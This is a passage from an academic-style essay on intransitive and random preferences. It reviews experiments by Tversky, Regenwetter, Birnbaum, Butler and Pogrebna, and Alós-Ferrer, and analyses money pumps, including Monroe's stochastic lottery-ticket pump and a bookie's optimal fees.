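Asking all three questions before preferences change would distinguish the adviser, who would never give a cycle, from Birnbaum's chooser, who always would. A money pump would also distinguish them if preferences changed slowly, because slow change protects a chooser from the pump only if the preferences that persist are transitive. With a 10% chance of a new draw before each offer, the adviser accepts about 10% of offers. Birnbaum's chooser accepts about 66% however fast preferences change, because during the first kind of block there is no top item at which to stop.

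Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023) identify a more general limit in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*. In their nontransitive model, the strength of preference for an option can depend on the values of all the others on offer, and the chooser picks each option with probability proportional to that strength. Without further restrictions, the model could fit any choice frequencies. They therefore add a monotonicity condition, which implies that making an option more valuable, with everything else unchanged, never makes the chooser less likely to pick it.

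They prove that a transitive model can then reproduce the same probabilities exactly. In that model, each option a has a value v_a that doesn't depend on the alternatives. The chooser selects the probabilities p_a that maximise the sum of v_a p_a minus a convex function C(p). This function can represent a preference for randomising, and models with stable values and added noise are a special case. The converse also holds, so choice data that fit one model will fit the other.

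But the proof covers one set of options at a time, and the cost function can differ from one pair to another. "Transitive" is therefore a weaker description here than it was for the adviser, who follows a complete ranking at every choice. Even if an option's value doesn't depend on the alternatives, choices can violate WST or the triangle inequality when costs vary freely between pairs. So the result doesn't provide Bob's adviser with a mixture of rankings. It does mean that a researcher who sees only choice frequencies may be unable to tell whether the alternatives changed how much an option was worth to the chooser or only how the chooser randomised. Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest also using decision times or brain imaging, but that requires further assumptions about how those measurements relate to preferences.

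## Tversky's gambles and the test of human cycles against noise

Some people may have preferences that really are cyclic because of the way they compare options. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gave the example of an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. When two applicants' scores differ by less than three points, the employer picks the one with more experience. Suppose three applicants score 100, 102 and 104, and the higher scorers have less experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of their experience, but prefers the third to the first because a four-point gap is large enough to matter. Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder.

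Tversky's main experiment applied the idea to five gambles, each of which pays either a prize or nothing. Researchers have since given the same gambles to Llama language models.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

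The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent in the table and the better chance of winning when they were far apart.

To find such people, he gave 18 Harvard students a preliminary session with three repetitions of each question. He kept the eight who usually chose the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and usually chose e over a. Someone tossing coins would pass this screening about 16% of the time. The eight came back once a week for five weeks and chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in to stop them from remembering their earlier answers.

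Participant 1 chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85%. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity (WST), always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and Tversky rejected WST for five of them at the 5% level. In an interview afterwards, one participant described the rule almost exactly, but when asked if it might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

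The screening doesn't bias the test of any one person, because the main experiment used new choices, but it prevents the results from showing how common cycles are. The results also depend on the gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 passed the screening with these gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the gaps in probability, and eight when he reduced the gaps between prizes. He also ran an experiment on choosing college applicants, with 15 students selected from 36. In that experiment, 31% of the triples were cyclic, compared with the 20% he would have expected under WST.

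### A mixture of rankings fits almost as well

Critics soon challenged Tversky's statistics. WST allows a region of probabilities, and the usual significance levels are wrong when the best-fitting probabilities lie on the edge of that region. *Transitivity of preferences* reports that Iverson and Falmagne corrected for this in 1985 and found only one significant violation. However, *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) reports that a Bayesian reanalysis by Iverson, Myung and Karabatsos in 2006 concluded that some of the participants did violate WST.

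Even a clear violation of WST wouldn't prove that a person's preferences are cyclic, since Jim's adviser violates it despite having a transitive ranking on any given day. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested Tversky's data against the triangle inequality, which every mixture of transitive rankings satisfies. Six of the eight participants violated it, but only one violation was statistically significant. Tversky had started with 18 students, and if the ten he sent away would have shown no significant violation, one in 18 is about what a test at the 5% level would produce by chance.

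Participant 1's results barely distinguish the two explanations. No ranking can put a above b, b above c, c above d, d above e and e above a. Any ranking can satisfy at most four of these five preferences, so a chooser with changing rankings can follow the cycle at most 80% of the time on average. Participant 1 followed it in 82 of 100 choices, but the full test gives a p-value of 0.34, so such a chooser could easily have produced these results.

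A bookie wouldn't care about the difference between 80% and 82%. Suppose participant 1 holds a, and the bookie offers e, then d, c, b and a, repeating any offer that the participant refuses. If each decision is independent and the fee is too small to affect it, a full cycle of five swaps takes 6.1 offers on average. A chooser who drew a new ranking for every offer and followed the cycle 80% of the time would take about 6.25. But if each ranking lasted for many offers, trading would nearly stop. The fees would have to be small in any case, since neighbouring gambles differ in expected value by only 6 to 12 cents.

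Regenwetter and colleagues also ran an experiment with 18 unscreened students. One set of gambles updated Tversky's prizes to between $22.40 and $28, another had equal expected values, and a third offered prizes such as movie rentals and coffees. Each student chose 20 times from each pair. Of the 54 sets of results, 18 fell outside the limits for a mixture, but only two did so significantly. Both came from the same student, and chance alone would produce up to about three.

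They found no significant violations among five people in another study, but four among 12 gray jays. But the test assumes that repeated answers are independent, and Birnbaum found signs that the students' answers were not.

### Why counting cycles misleads

Counting people's cycles is simpler but is a poor measure of how intransitive they are, as Regenwetter and colleagues show using two sets of shapes numbered from 0 to 101. Someone prefers octagons with larger numbers, except that they prefer octagon 0 to octagon 2. This creates one cycle, because they prefer 2 to 1, 1 to 0 and 0 to 2. The same person prefers triangles with larger numbers, except that they prefer triangle 0 to triangle 101. This creates 100 cycles, because every triangle in between forms a cycle with those two. In both cases, reversing a single preference would make the whole ranking transitive.

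The same problem arises with real choices. Tversky's participant 1 violated six triangle inequalities and participant 5 only one, but participant 5's result was less likely to occur by chance. In the newer experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues split each student's choices into 20 passes through all ten pairs and counted the cyclic triples. One student produced 49 of a possible 100 cyclic triples with the equal-value gambles and still satisfied every triangle inequality. The student who significantly violated the inequality with Tversky's gambles produced only 29.

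Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would produce about 50 cyclic triples. Coin tossing also satisfies the triangle inequality, because it gives the same choice probabilities as picking a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. A high count can therefore come from near-indifference, and a chooser with a few strong cycles but otherwise consistent preferences can have a low count.

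### Birnbaum's test with repeated patterns

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum instead asks many people the same questions twice and looks at who gives the same combination of answers both times. In his "true and error" model, each person has a true preference for each pair, and these preferences need not be transitive. Each question also has its own error rate e, below 50%, which can be estimated from the share of people who change their answer, 2e(1 − e).

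If a proportion p of people truly prefer A to C, the share who choose A both times is

p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e².

Birnbaum and Gutierrez give an example in which 32% of people change their answer when asked the same question twice, so the error rate e is 20%. If only 4% choose A both times, nobody truly prefers A, because two errors would produce that 4% (20% × 20%). If 34% choose A both times, half of people truly prefer it. With three questions, there are eight combinations of true preferences, two of them cyclic. The researcher estimates how common each combination is, then checks whether a model in which nobody has a cyclic preference fits the data just as well.

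Birnbaum and Gutierrez gave Tversky's gambles to hundreds of people and found that very few repeated a cyclic pattern. They were also testing the priority heuristic, under which people ignore differences of less than ten percentage points in the chance of winning and choose the larger prize. The heuristic predicts that most people will cycle when the chances are 29%, 38% and 46%. Cycles were slightly more common, but still rare, when the researchers showed the probabilities as pie charts without numbers, as Tversky had. Most of the people who seemed to cycle did not behave as a lexicographic semiorder predicts.

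Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, tested three sets of lotteries for which two other theories predict cycles. In one set, A was a 50% chance of $100, B was a 90% chance of $50, and C was $37 for certain. They asked 127 students each question twice, swapping the positions of the options, and repeated this about 20 minutes later. In the first round for this set, nine students cycled the first time and eight the second, but only two gave the same cycle both times, while 74 gave the same transitive pattern both times. The results were similar for the other sets and for 162 people recruited online.

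Birnbaum and Schmidt concluded that they could retain the hypothesis that everyone was transitive, which is weaker than showing that everyone was. One student gave the same cycle all four times in the first set, which someone with a transitive ranking and a 20% error rate would do only about once in 3,700 attempts. Error is a more plausible explanation if one of the three questions was close to a coin toss for that student. Either way, such people were rare.

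### Lotteries that make people cycle

The economists Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden were more confident that cycles were real. In regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden developed, the value of an option depends partly on what the chooser would miss by rejecting the alternative. This can make preferences cyclic, and Loomes and his colleagues proposed that such cycles explain preference reversals, in which people's choices contradict the prices they put on the options. In experiments they published in 1989 and 1991, cycles ran more often in the direction regret theory predicts than in the opposite direction. They argued that random error should have produced both equally often.

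Sopher and Gigliotti replied that unequal error rates could produce the same imbalance, although their explanation needed some estimated rates above 25%. Critics objected that Sopher and Gigliotti had chosen the error rates to explain the cycles away. Starmer and Sugden found the imbalance again in 1998, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. But stable differences in error rates would also produce it each time. *Risky decision making* (2016) describes both this evidence and Tversky's as inconclusive.

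Butler and Pogrebna provide stronger evidence, because they looked at repeated patterns, as Birnbaum recommends. Their 100 students answered all the questions about 11 sets of lotteries twice, with other tasks in between. One set was a control based on the lotteries in standard preference-reversal experiments. Students' answers formed a cycle in 26.5% of passes through the other ten sets. In 366 cases, a student gave the same three answers both times, and 117 of these repeated patterns were cyclic.

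If cycles come from error, they should be less common among repeated answers than in single passes, but in some sets they were more common. In the set where around 60% of passes were cyclic, 31 students gave the same answers twice, and 26 of them repeated a cycle. That is hard to explain with transitive rankings and independent errors. As long as each error rate is below 50%, cycles should make up at most half of the repeated patterns, even if students have different rankings or change them between passes. If the true share were half, the chance of 26 or more cycles among 31 repeated patterns would be about 1 in 10,000.

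Students who answered more consistently also produced more cycles. Those who changed ten or fewer answers between passes averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the rest. In the control set, only one student repeated a cycle, while 51 repeated a transitive pattern.

The number of cycles depends heavily on the lotteries. Butler and Pogrebna took the set that had produced the most cycles and raised X's lower prize from £3 to £5, cut Z's from £5 to £3 and raised Z's top prize from £27 to £30. The number of cycles fell from 119 to 42 out of 200. The same students answered both sets, so a general tendency to make errors can't explain the difference. Errors could explain it only if their rates changed a great deal with small changes in the prizes.

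Pooling the students' choices hides most of the evidence for cycles that the repeated patterns show here. In the set with the most cycles, students chose Y over X 143 times out of 200, Z over Y 129 times and X over Z 146 times. These add up to 418 choices in the direction of the cycle. A mixture of rankings would produce at most 400 on average, so the excess could easily be chance.

Birnbaum accepted part of the result, since his 2020 reanalysis still found cyclic preferences in three of the 11 sets, but he rejected the explanation that people cycle because they choose the option more likely to win. In 2023 he argued that neither WST nor the triangle inequality is a proper way to compare transitive and cyclic models when preferences vary and people make errors. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) reports that this later work found seven of 22 people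 had cyclic preferences at least some of the time.

Birnbaum and Schmidt found only two cycles among 76 repeated patterns, while Butler and Pogrebna found 26 among 31. These results are more compatible than they first seem, because the two groups used different lotteries. Most people seem to choose transitively most of the time, but some choices make many of them cycle.

### What response times add

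Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to try to avoid choosing a noise model. People usually decide faster when their preference is stronger. A slow choice is therefore more likely to be an error, because the chooser was closer to indifference.

Let S be the strength of preference for x over y at a particular moment, including any noise. The chooser picks x if S is positive and y if it is negative, and answers faster the further S is from zero. The average of S can be written as

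E[S] = ∫₀^∞ [P(S > z) − P(S < −z)] dz.

For each z, the first probability is the chance that the chooser picks x before a certain deadline, and the second is the chance that they pick y before it. If the chooser is at least as likely to pick x as y before every deadline, the average of S can't be negative. The researcher can then conclude that the chooser prefers x on average, without knowing the shape of the noise.

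This becomes a test of transitivity if the noise averages zero. When preferences come from utilities, the average of S for x over y is the utility of x minus that of y. Around a cycle of three items, these differences add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. If response times show a positive average for A over B, B over C and C over A, no transitive ranking with zero-average noise can explain the choices.

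The method also applies when a person's ranking changes. Suppose the strength of the adviser's preference depends on how many places apart two options are in her ranking. If she ranks A one place above B on two days and B two places above A on the third, her average preference is zero and her fastest choices are for B. The method would not classify her preferences as cyclic.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing experiments. In one, 60 people each made 960 choices between lotteries, seeing every pair 48 times. In the other, 30 people in a brain scanner each made 200 choices between five lotteries much like Tversky's, seeing every pair 20 times. The test identified a preference for 57% of pairs in the first experiment and 77% in the second. When it identified every preference around a possible cycle, those preferences were cyclic 19% of the time in the first experiment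 and 14% in the second.

These figures are averages across participants, who differed widely. In the second experiment, the share of cyclic preferences ranged from zero to 50%. The test confirmed only some of each person's violations of WST, on average 19% in the first experiment and 40% in the second. The rest could be due to noise or to real cycles.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard this as conclusive evidence of nontransitive preferences. But the theorem is about true probabilities and response-time distributions, and they had to estimate both from a limited number of choices. They count a preference as revealed if the estimated curve for one option is always above the curve for the other, with no margin for sampling error. One participant they cite as an example of a real cycle chose each lottery over the next 65%, 90% and 60% of the time. With 20 choices per pair, an indifferent person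 would choose a given option at least 60% of the time in a quarter of cases.

The method allows for almost any pattern of errors, but it also assumes that faster answers reflect stronger momentary preferences. Response times could be misleading if people sometimes pressed the wrong button quickly, or used a quick rule for some pairs and thought carefully about others. The researchers tested for effects of time limits and inattention and found none that changed their results. Even so, the method replaces an assumption about errors with one about response times, which may be more plausible but still needs testing.

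### When a cyclic rule improves accuracy

Tversky doubted that the cycles he found were necessarily irrational. Comparing options one attribute at a time takes less effort than working out an overall value for each, and it may work well outside experiments designed to exploit it. But he noted that a car buyer might add one cheap accessory after another until the price had risen from $2,089 to $2,593, then realise that the basic car would have been better.

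In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos and colleagues (2016) give a more specific reason why a cyclic rule might be useful. They studied choices in which people see several samples of each option's value over time, and found that people give less weight to whichever option has the lower value at that moment. They call this selective integration.

Halving the lower sample at each step of a comparison can create cycles even without noise. Suppose the chooser compares two options at a time, and the samples are 1, 3, 2 for A; 3, 2, 1 for B; and 2, 1, 3 for C. Each option's samples add up to 6. After the halving, A beats B by 5.5 to 4.5, and B beats C and C beats A by the same score. The preferences are cyclic because each option has the higher sample at two of the three steps when compared with the next.

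The same rule can make choices between unequal options more accurate. If D has samples of 4, 3, 2 and E has 3, 2, 1, the totals are 9 and 6, but halving the lower number in each pair changes them to 9 and 3. If the chooser's comparison of the totals has a random error with a standard deviation of 3, halving raises the chance of correctly picking D from 84% to 98%, because it doubles the gap without changing the size of the error.

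This advantage depends on when the noise occurs. Selective integration helps against "late" noise, which enters after the chooser has compared the samples. Tsetsos and colleagues found that people with more late noise relied more on selective integration, and in a separate experiment they found significant violations of WST with options of equal value. The rule can also favor the worse option. If one option has samples of 6, 4, 4 and the other has 2, 5, 5, the first has the higher total, but halving the lower number in each pair makes the second look better.

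Noise can therefore cause cycles directly, and it can also be a reason to use a rule that produces them. A chooser who cycles among equally good options loses nothing until someone charges for the swaps. Whether selective integration benefits the chooser overall depends on how often they meet someone who exploits their cycles for money and how often they face noisy choices between options that differ in value.

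### The noise model and the number of repetitions

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe two earlier analyses of the brain-scanner experiment that reached different conclusions from the same choices. The first compared several kinds of model. Models that allow cyclic preferences fitted seven of the 30 participants best, a fixed ranking with trembles fitted eight best, and a mixture of rankings fitted six best. The second found that a model based on Tversky's idea of comparing attributes, which can violate WST, fitted 14 of the 30 well.

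Every noise model also leaves some real cycles undetected. Suppose someone truly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A but makes an error a third of the time on each pair. Their choice probabilities are all 2/3, the same as the adviser's. These probabilities satisfy the triangle inequality, so more repetitions would not help a test of that inequality detect the cycle. Birnbaum's method could identify it from repeated choice patterns, but only if the person's true preferences stay the same between repetitions and their errors are independent.

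With a lower error rate, a test of the triangle inequality can detect the cycle given enough choices. The table below assumes 20 repetitions of each pair and a test at the 5% level that counts how many of the 60 choices follow the cycle. Under a mixture of rankings, at most 40 choices follow the cycle on average, and the test detects a cycle only if at least 47 do.

| Error rate on each pair | Expected choices following the cycle | Chance of detecting it |
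|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 | over 99% |
| 20% | 48 | about 70% |
| 25% | 45 | about 33% |

Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test would detect 77% of violations with 20 repetitions. But they drew the choice probabilities for their simulations at random from all possible values, and none of the 1,000 simulated data sets satisfied every inequality, so most of the violations were probably large. Cycles hidden by frequent errors are harder to detect. With an error rate of 25%, the simple test needs about 60 repetitions of each pair for an 80% chance of finding the cycle, three times as many as Tversky used. More repetitions also give people more time to change their preferences and more chances to remember their earlier answers.

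## A lottery ticket sold and bought back at a lower price

A trader can profit from inconsistent choices with only one item if the chooser will buy it at one price and sell it back at a lower one. Monroe (2018), in *Stochastic models in experimental economics*, calls this a "stochastic money pump". An experimenter offers someone a lottery ticket for 55.50 that pays 10 or 100 with equal chance. If the person buys it, the experimenter offers to buy it back for 54.50 before the draw. Anyone who accepts both offers loses one unit of money and no longer has the ticket.

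Buying the ticket makes sense only if it is worth at least 55.50, and selling it only if it is worth at most 54.50. Someone who loses money by doing both has therefore either made an error or changed their mind about the ticket's value. Monroe argues that it matters a great deal which of the two a model assumes.

### Three choosers with the same odds

The ticket pays 55 on average. Monroe compares three people, Amy, Beth and Cate, who would be equally likely to fall for the scheme.

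Amy has random preferences, so in the terms used earlier she follows a mixture of rankings. Her attitude to risk changes before each choice. Monroe gives her the utility function x^(1−r)/(1−r) and draws r from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. When r is zero, she values the ticket at exactly 55. When r is below about −0.023, she likes risk enough to pay 55.50, and when it is above about 0.023, she dislikes risk enough to accept 54.50. Each happens 40.8% of the time.

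Beth always values the ticket at 55 but makes logit errors, with a noise scale s of 1.35. Each trade would cost her 0.50, so she accepts it with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.5/1.35)), which is also 40.8%.

Cate also values the ticket at 55, and she trembles on 81.6% of occasions, meaning she chooses by tossing a coin. Half of those tosses give the wrong choice, so her error rate is again 40.8%. That rate is absurdly high for a real person, but Monroe chose it to match the other two.

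If the two decisions are independent, each of them loses a unit with probability 0.408 × 0.408, or about 16.7%. For Amy, independence means that her attitude to risk is drawn afresh between the two offers. If her attitude stayed the same, she would never sell the ticket back, because it can't be worth both more than 55.50 and less than 54.50 to her. If there were a 10% chance of a new draw between the offers, her chance of losing the unit would fall to 1.7%. Beth's and Cate's would stay at 16.7% if their errors were still independent.

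### What the experimenter earns

Valuing the ticket at 55, the experimenter gains 0.50 by selling it and another 0.50 by buying it back.

| What the chooser does | Probability | Experimenter's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the ticket | 59% | 0 |
| Buys the ticket and keeps it | 24% | 0.50 |
| Buys the ticket and sells it back | 17% | 1.00 |

The expected gain is about 0.29 per attempt. The experimenter makes the second offer only if the chooser accepts the first, so an attempt takes 1.4 offers on average and the gain is about 0.20 per offer. The scheme makes money only if an attempt costs less than 0.29. If each attempt used staff time worth 1, the experimenter would lose 0.71 per attempt on average, even though one attempt in six succeeded completely.

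The experimenter also takes on a risk absent from the classic pump. In the 24% of attempts where the buyer keeps the ticket, the experimenter gains 45.50 if the ticket pays 10 and loses 44.50 if it pays 100. The experimenter's gain per attempt therefore has a standard deviation of about 22, which is 77 times the average gain. Even if offers cost nothing, the experimenter would need around 16,000 attempts, each with its own draw, for a 95% chance of being ahead.

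The experimenter could avoid most of this risk by buying a matching ticket elsewhere for 55, if anyone sells one, or by delaying the draw and repeating each refused offer until the chooser accepts. With repeated offers, a complete round trip would take 4.9 offers on average and earn exactly 1, so the gain per offer would still be about 0.20.

The experimenter profits equally from the three choosers only at these prices. If the experimenter sells at 60 and buys back at 50, Cate, as a trembler, still accepts each offer 40.8% of the time, while Beth accepts each only 2.4% of the time. Amy buys 0.6% of the time and sells back 1.3% of the time. The experimenter's expected gain per attempt rises to 2.87 with Cate but falls to 0.12 with Beth and 0.03 with Amy. Cate would pay 101 for the ticket as often as she pays 55.50. Amy would never pay 101, because no attitude to risk makes a ticket worth more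 than its top prize.

### Two mistakes or two improvements

Monroe measures welfare by certainty equivalents. A ticket's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the chooser considers just as good. A choice adds to welfare if the chosen option has a higher certainty equivalent than the best alternative, and subtracts from it otherwise.

The ticket is always worth 55 to Beth and Cate, so buying it for 55.50 and selling it for 54.50 are mistakes that cost 0.50 each. Together they cost 1, which equals the money lost.

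Amy's case is different because she makes no mistakes. Suppose she values the ticket at 57 when she buys it and at 53 when she sells it, which are close to her average values when she accepts each offer. She gains 1.50 from each trade, so by this measure she is 3 better off, although the trades leave her with the same possessions and one unit less money.

Monroe also describes Emma, whose attitude to risk varies like Amy's and who trembles as often as Cate. She accepts each offer 48% of the time and loses a unit in 23% of attempts. Monroe calculates a 3.9% chance that she loses it through two trades that both suited her at the time. But this calculation treats her choices as independent of her attitude to risk. She is more likely to buy the ticket when she wants it, and allowing for that raises the figure to 5.8%, so a quarter of her losses involve no mistake.

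### Monroe's case against random preferences

Monroe thinks that Amy's supposed gain disqualifies random preferences as a standard of rational choice. One of the criteria is "economic sustainability", under which people ought not to choose in ways that systematically strip them of their assets. An acceptable theory must therefore describe someone who loses money this way as worse off than if they had never traded. The error and tremble models do this, but the random-preference model describes Amy as better off.

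Neither trade looks bad by itself, since someone could reasonably prefer the ticket to 55.50, or prefer 54.50 to the ticket. Monroe points out that the same is true of the classic pump, where the loss appears only with the last trade.

The other criterion is that people should be willing to correct choices that violate the theory. Monroe recalls a conference in Paris in 1952 at which the economist Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage to choose between some lotteries. Savage's answers violated an axiom of expected utility theory, which he had been defending. When Allais pointed this out, Savage said he had made a mistake and would change his answers. Monroe relies on the market, rather than another person, to expose such violations, and cites an experiment by Chu and Chu in which arbitrage made inconsistent choices rarer.

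Beth could learn from her losses and make fewer errors. It is less clear what Amy should correct, since each of her choices was the best one given her attitude to risk at the time. Monroe concludes that economists should not use random preferences to analyse choices between lotteries, even if random preferences fit the data better, but says they may be useful in other settings.

### Cubitt and Sugden's objection

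Money-pump arguments usually go from inconsistent preferences to losses, and then from losses to irrationality. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, dispute the first step. They formally define invulnerability to money pumps and prove that behaviour can be invulnerable while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. Such behaviour can also meet a requirement about making full use of opportunities to gain. They need two extra conditions to derive consistent preferences. According to Monroe, they conclude that "money pump arguments are a failure" relative to the arguments' original aims.

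Suppose Amy's attitude to risk keeps changing but she refuses to sell anything for less than she paid. She still buys the ticket 40.8% of the time but never sells it back for 54.50, so the experimenter can no longer take a guaranteed unit from her, however much her preferences vary. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden describe another chooser, who has non-transitive preferences between pairs but can't be pumped into bankruptcy. According to Gustafsson, the idea is that people avoid paying for something if they would regret having turned it down when it was free.

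Gustafsson rejects this defence because the regret concerns the earlier refusal, which the chooser can no longer change. He would object to Amy's rule for a similar reason. He assumes a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, so the price she already paid should not matter. The rule protects her money, but it can leave her holding a ticket she would rather sell.

Losses don't prove that preferences are inconsistent either. Monroe mentions Shel Silverstein's poem "Smart", in which a boy trades a dollar for two quarters, the quarters for three dimes, the dimes for four nickels and the nickels for five pennies. His preference for more coins is complete and transitive, but he loses 95 cents. Beth also loses money, even though the value she places on the ticket never changes.

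None of this defeats Monroe's argument, which doesn't need the step that Cubitt and Sugden attack. Monroe assumes only that a sure loss makes people worse off, and says that Cubitt and Sugden accept this. But given their objection, the argument shows at most that the model describes Amy's losses wrongly, not that she must have a fixed value for the ticket.

### When the change is real

The best reply to Monroe is that a real change of taste or circumstance is not a mistake. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden defends a view of the self that supports this reply. He holds that people can regard the preferences they will act on in future as their own, even if they don't yet know what those preferences will be or would like them to be different. Accepting future preferences in this way means leaving future decisions to oneself. If Amy thinks of herself like this, both trades were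 hers to make and she need not apologise for either.

Gustafsson defends money-pump arguments but also leaves room for this reply, because his pumps hold the chooser's preferences constant and he sees nothing irrational in revising them. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) goes further, questioning whether being exploitable must prove irrationality. It suggests that rationality in action is a local requirement, so each of Amy's trades could be rational even if the pair loses money. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* notes that consumers with changing tastes are generally open to money pumps, so it would be odd to treat every such loss as a sign of error.

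Suppose Amy buys the ticket for 55.50 when it is worth 57 to her. That afternoon her car breaks down and she needs cash for the repair. A gamble is now less attractive, so the ticket is worth only 53 to her, and she sells it for 54.50. Monroe is right that she is worse off than if she had never traded, but selling was still sensible. If she had kept the ticket, she would have been down 2.50 instead of 1, because she paid 55.50 for something now worth 53 to her.

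The claim that she gained 3 is wrong because it counts the two trades but ignores the change in the ticket's value to her between them. She gained 1.50 from the purchase, lost 4 when that value fell, and gained 1.50 from the sale. The total is −1, which matches her monetary loss. A random-preference model that includes the change in value therefore meets Monroe's requirement that the loss should count as a loss, without treating either trade as a mistake. His argument works against adding up gains measured by different preferences, but it doesn't rule out random preferences themselves.

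The reply is much weaker if the car is fine and the two offers come a minute apart. The numbers are the same, but Amy gets nothing from owning the ticket for that minute, whereas Jim's adviser could use the nearest place on campus before her ranking changed. The ticket is useful to Amy only if she holds it until the draw. If she knows her attitude to risk will change again before then, the 57 she would pay now is a poor guide to what the ticket will be worth to her. She should expect to value it at about 55, and would then refuse both offers. So even if her changes of attitude are real, acting on them can be a mistake when she knows they won't last.

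Competition might also reduce the harm. In *The opportunity criterion*, Sugden models an economy in which rational arbitrageurs compete to trade with consumers who aren't rational. One interpretation of his result is that the overall effects of money pumps are then benign, even if people's preferences are unstable or incoherent. In the ticket example, suppose each offer costs 0.02 to make and rivals cut their margins until they just cover that cost. They would sell to Beth at about 55.04 and buy back at about 54.96. Her expected loss per attempt would fall from 0.29 to 0.03, and someone whose circumstances had changed could sell the ticket for almost what they had paid.

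But losing less on each trade doesn't necessarily mean losing less in total. Ten rivals who each made one attempt would together cost Beth about 0.30, as much as the single experimenter did before. Gustafsson makes the general point that competition reduces each exploiter's profit, but the people they exploit still lose their money.

Some people may also want to limit their freedom to act on their future preferences. Christian Schubert, in a critique also called *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015), objects that Sugden's account dismisses any wish to constrain oneself. In his reply, Sugden accepts that some people would choose constraints, for example against addictive products, but considers such cases exceptional. Someone who keeps losing money on tickets might well be one of these exceptions.

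### Asking the chooser in advance

It would help to know whether a particular loss came from errors or changing preferences. Ke (2018) points out in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness* that the two can produce identical behaviour when people make a single round of choices. They can be told apart when people first choose which options they will face later. Someone whose tastes change values a larger set, because they can pick whatever suits them at the time, while someone who makes mistakes may prefer a smaller set because it leaves less room for error.

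Suppose Beth already owns the ticket and can decide whether the experimenter may offer her 54.50 for it tomorrow. If the offer comes, she will keep a ticket worth 55 to her 59.2% of the time and otherwise sell it. The offer would therefore leave her with 54.80 on average, so she should be willing to pay up to 0.20 to prevent it. Amy will sell only if the ticket is worth less than 54.50 to her tomorrow. If she accepts tomorrow's attitude to risk as her own, as Sugden's account suggests, she should be willing to pay about 0.65 to ensure the offer comes.

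The test would be hard to run. Ke assumes that people predict their own mistakes correctly on average, and that they make mistakes in the same way when choosing their future options. With the same noise scale of 1.35, Beth would block the offer only 54% of the time if blocking it were free. An experimenter would need about 1,100 such choices for an 80% chance of distinguishing her from someone who chose by tossing a coin.

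The results could also be misleading. If Amy values the ticket at 57 today and judges tomorrow's sale by today's attitude, selling for 54.50 looks like a loss of 2.50. She would then pay to block the offer, as Beth would, even though Amy never makes an error. Someone who welcomes the offer probably has changing preferences, but someone who blocks it might expect to make mistakes or might disagree with their future self.

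Another approach is to ask people how confident they are in their choices. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tests this method and two others in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. The second method checks whether people have misunderstood the choice. The third looks for the same pattern of behaviour in similar tasks without risk, where mistakes can be identified objectively. For the ticket, such a task could offer a package that always pays 55 but takes some arithmetic to value.

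The methods often disagreed. The comparison with risk-free tasks implied that avoiding small risks was a mistake, while the confidence ratings implied that taking them was. Checking for misunderstandings was more reliable, but missed many choices that were objectively wrong. Bernheim and colleagues found that low confidence often had nothing to do with mistakes. Some people were unsure whether a gamble would turn out well, and others were close to indifferent. Both are likely with a ticket priced within 0.50 of its average payout, so Amy could report as little confidence as Beth.

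## A bookie trading three items in a circle

The experimenter who traded lottery tickets fixed both prices in advance. A bookie who knows how a chooser's errors respond to price can set better prices, and can also do this with three items. The chooser starts with A. As in the classic pump, the bookie offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B. But this bookie sets a separate fee for each swap and repeats any offer the chooser refuses.

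### The best fees

Let g be what a swap is worth to the chooser in money, which is negative if the new item is worse, and let f be the fee. With logit noise, the chooser accepts with probability

1 / (1 + exp((f − g)/s)).

This assumes that the chooser considers each offer on its own and makes an independent error each time. It also assumes that the bookie knows s and the value of every swap.

A swap takes 1 + exp((f − g)/s) offers on average, which is 1 divided by the probability of acceptance. The bookie's income per offer is therefore the three fees in a lap divided by the average number of offers in a lap. Call the highest possible value of this ratio R. Raising a fee by a cent brings in an extra cent per lap, but it also makes the lap longer, and each extra offer could have earned R elsewhere in the circle. At the best fee the two effects cancel, which happens when

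f = g + s ln(s/R).

The bookie should therefore charge what each swap is worth plus the same surcharge every time. The chooser then accepts every swap with the same probability, and each takes 1 + s/R offers on average. To earn R per offer, the average fee has to be R(1 + s/R), or R + s. If m is the average of the three values of g, the average fee is also m + s ln(s/R). Setting these equal and rearranging gives

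R = s · W(exp(m/s − 1)).

W is the Lambert function. W(x) is the number w for which w times e^w equals x, so W(0) is 0, W(1) is about 0.567 and W(e) is 1. It has no simpler formula, but it increases with x and most mathematical software can calculate it.

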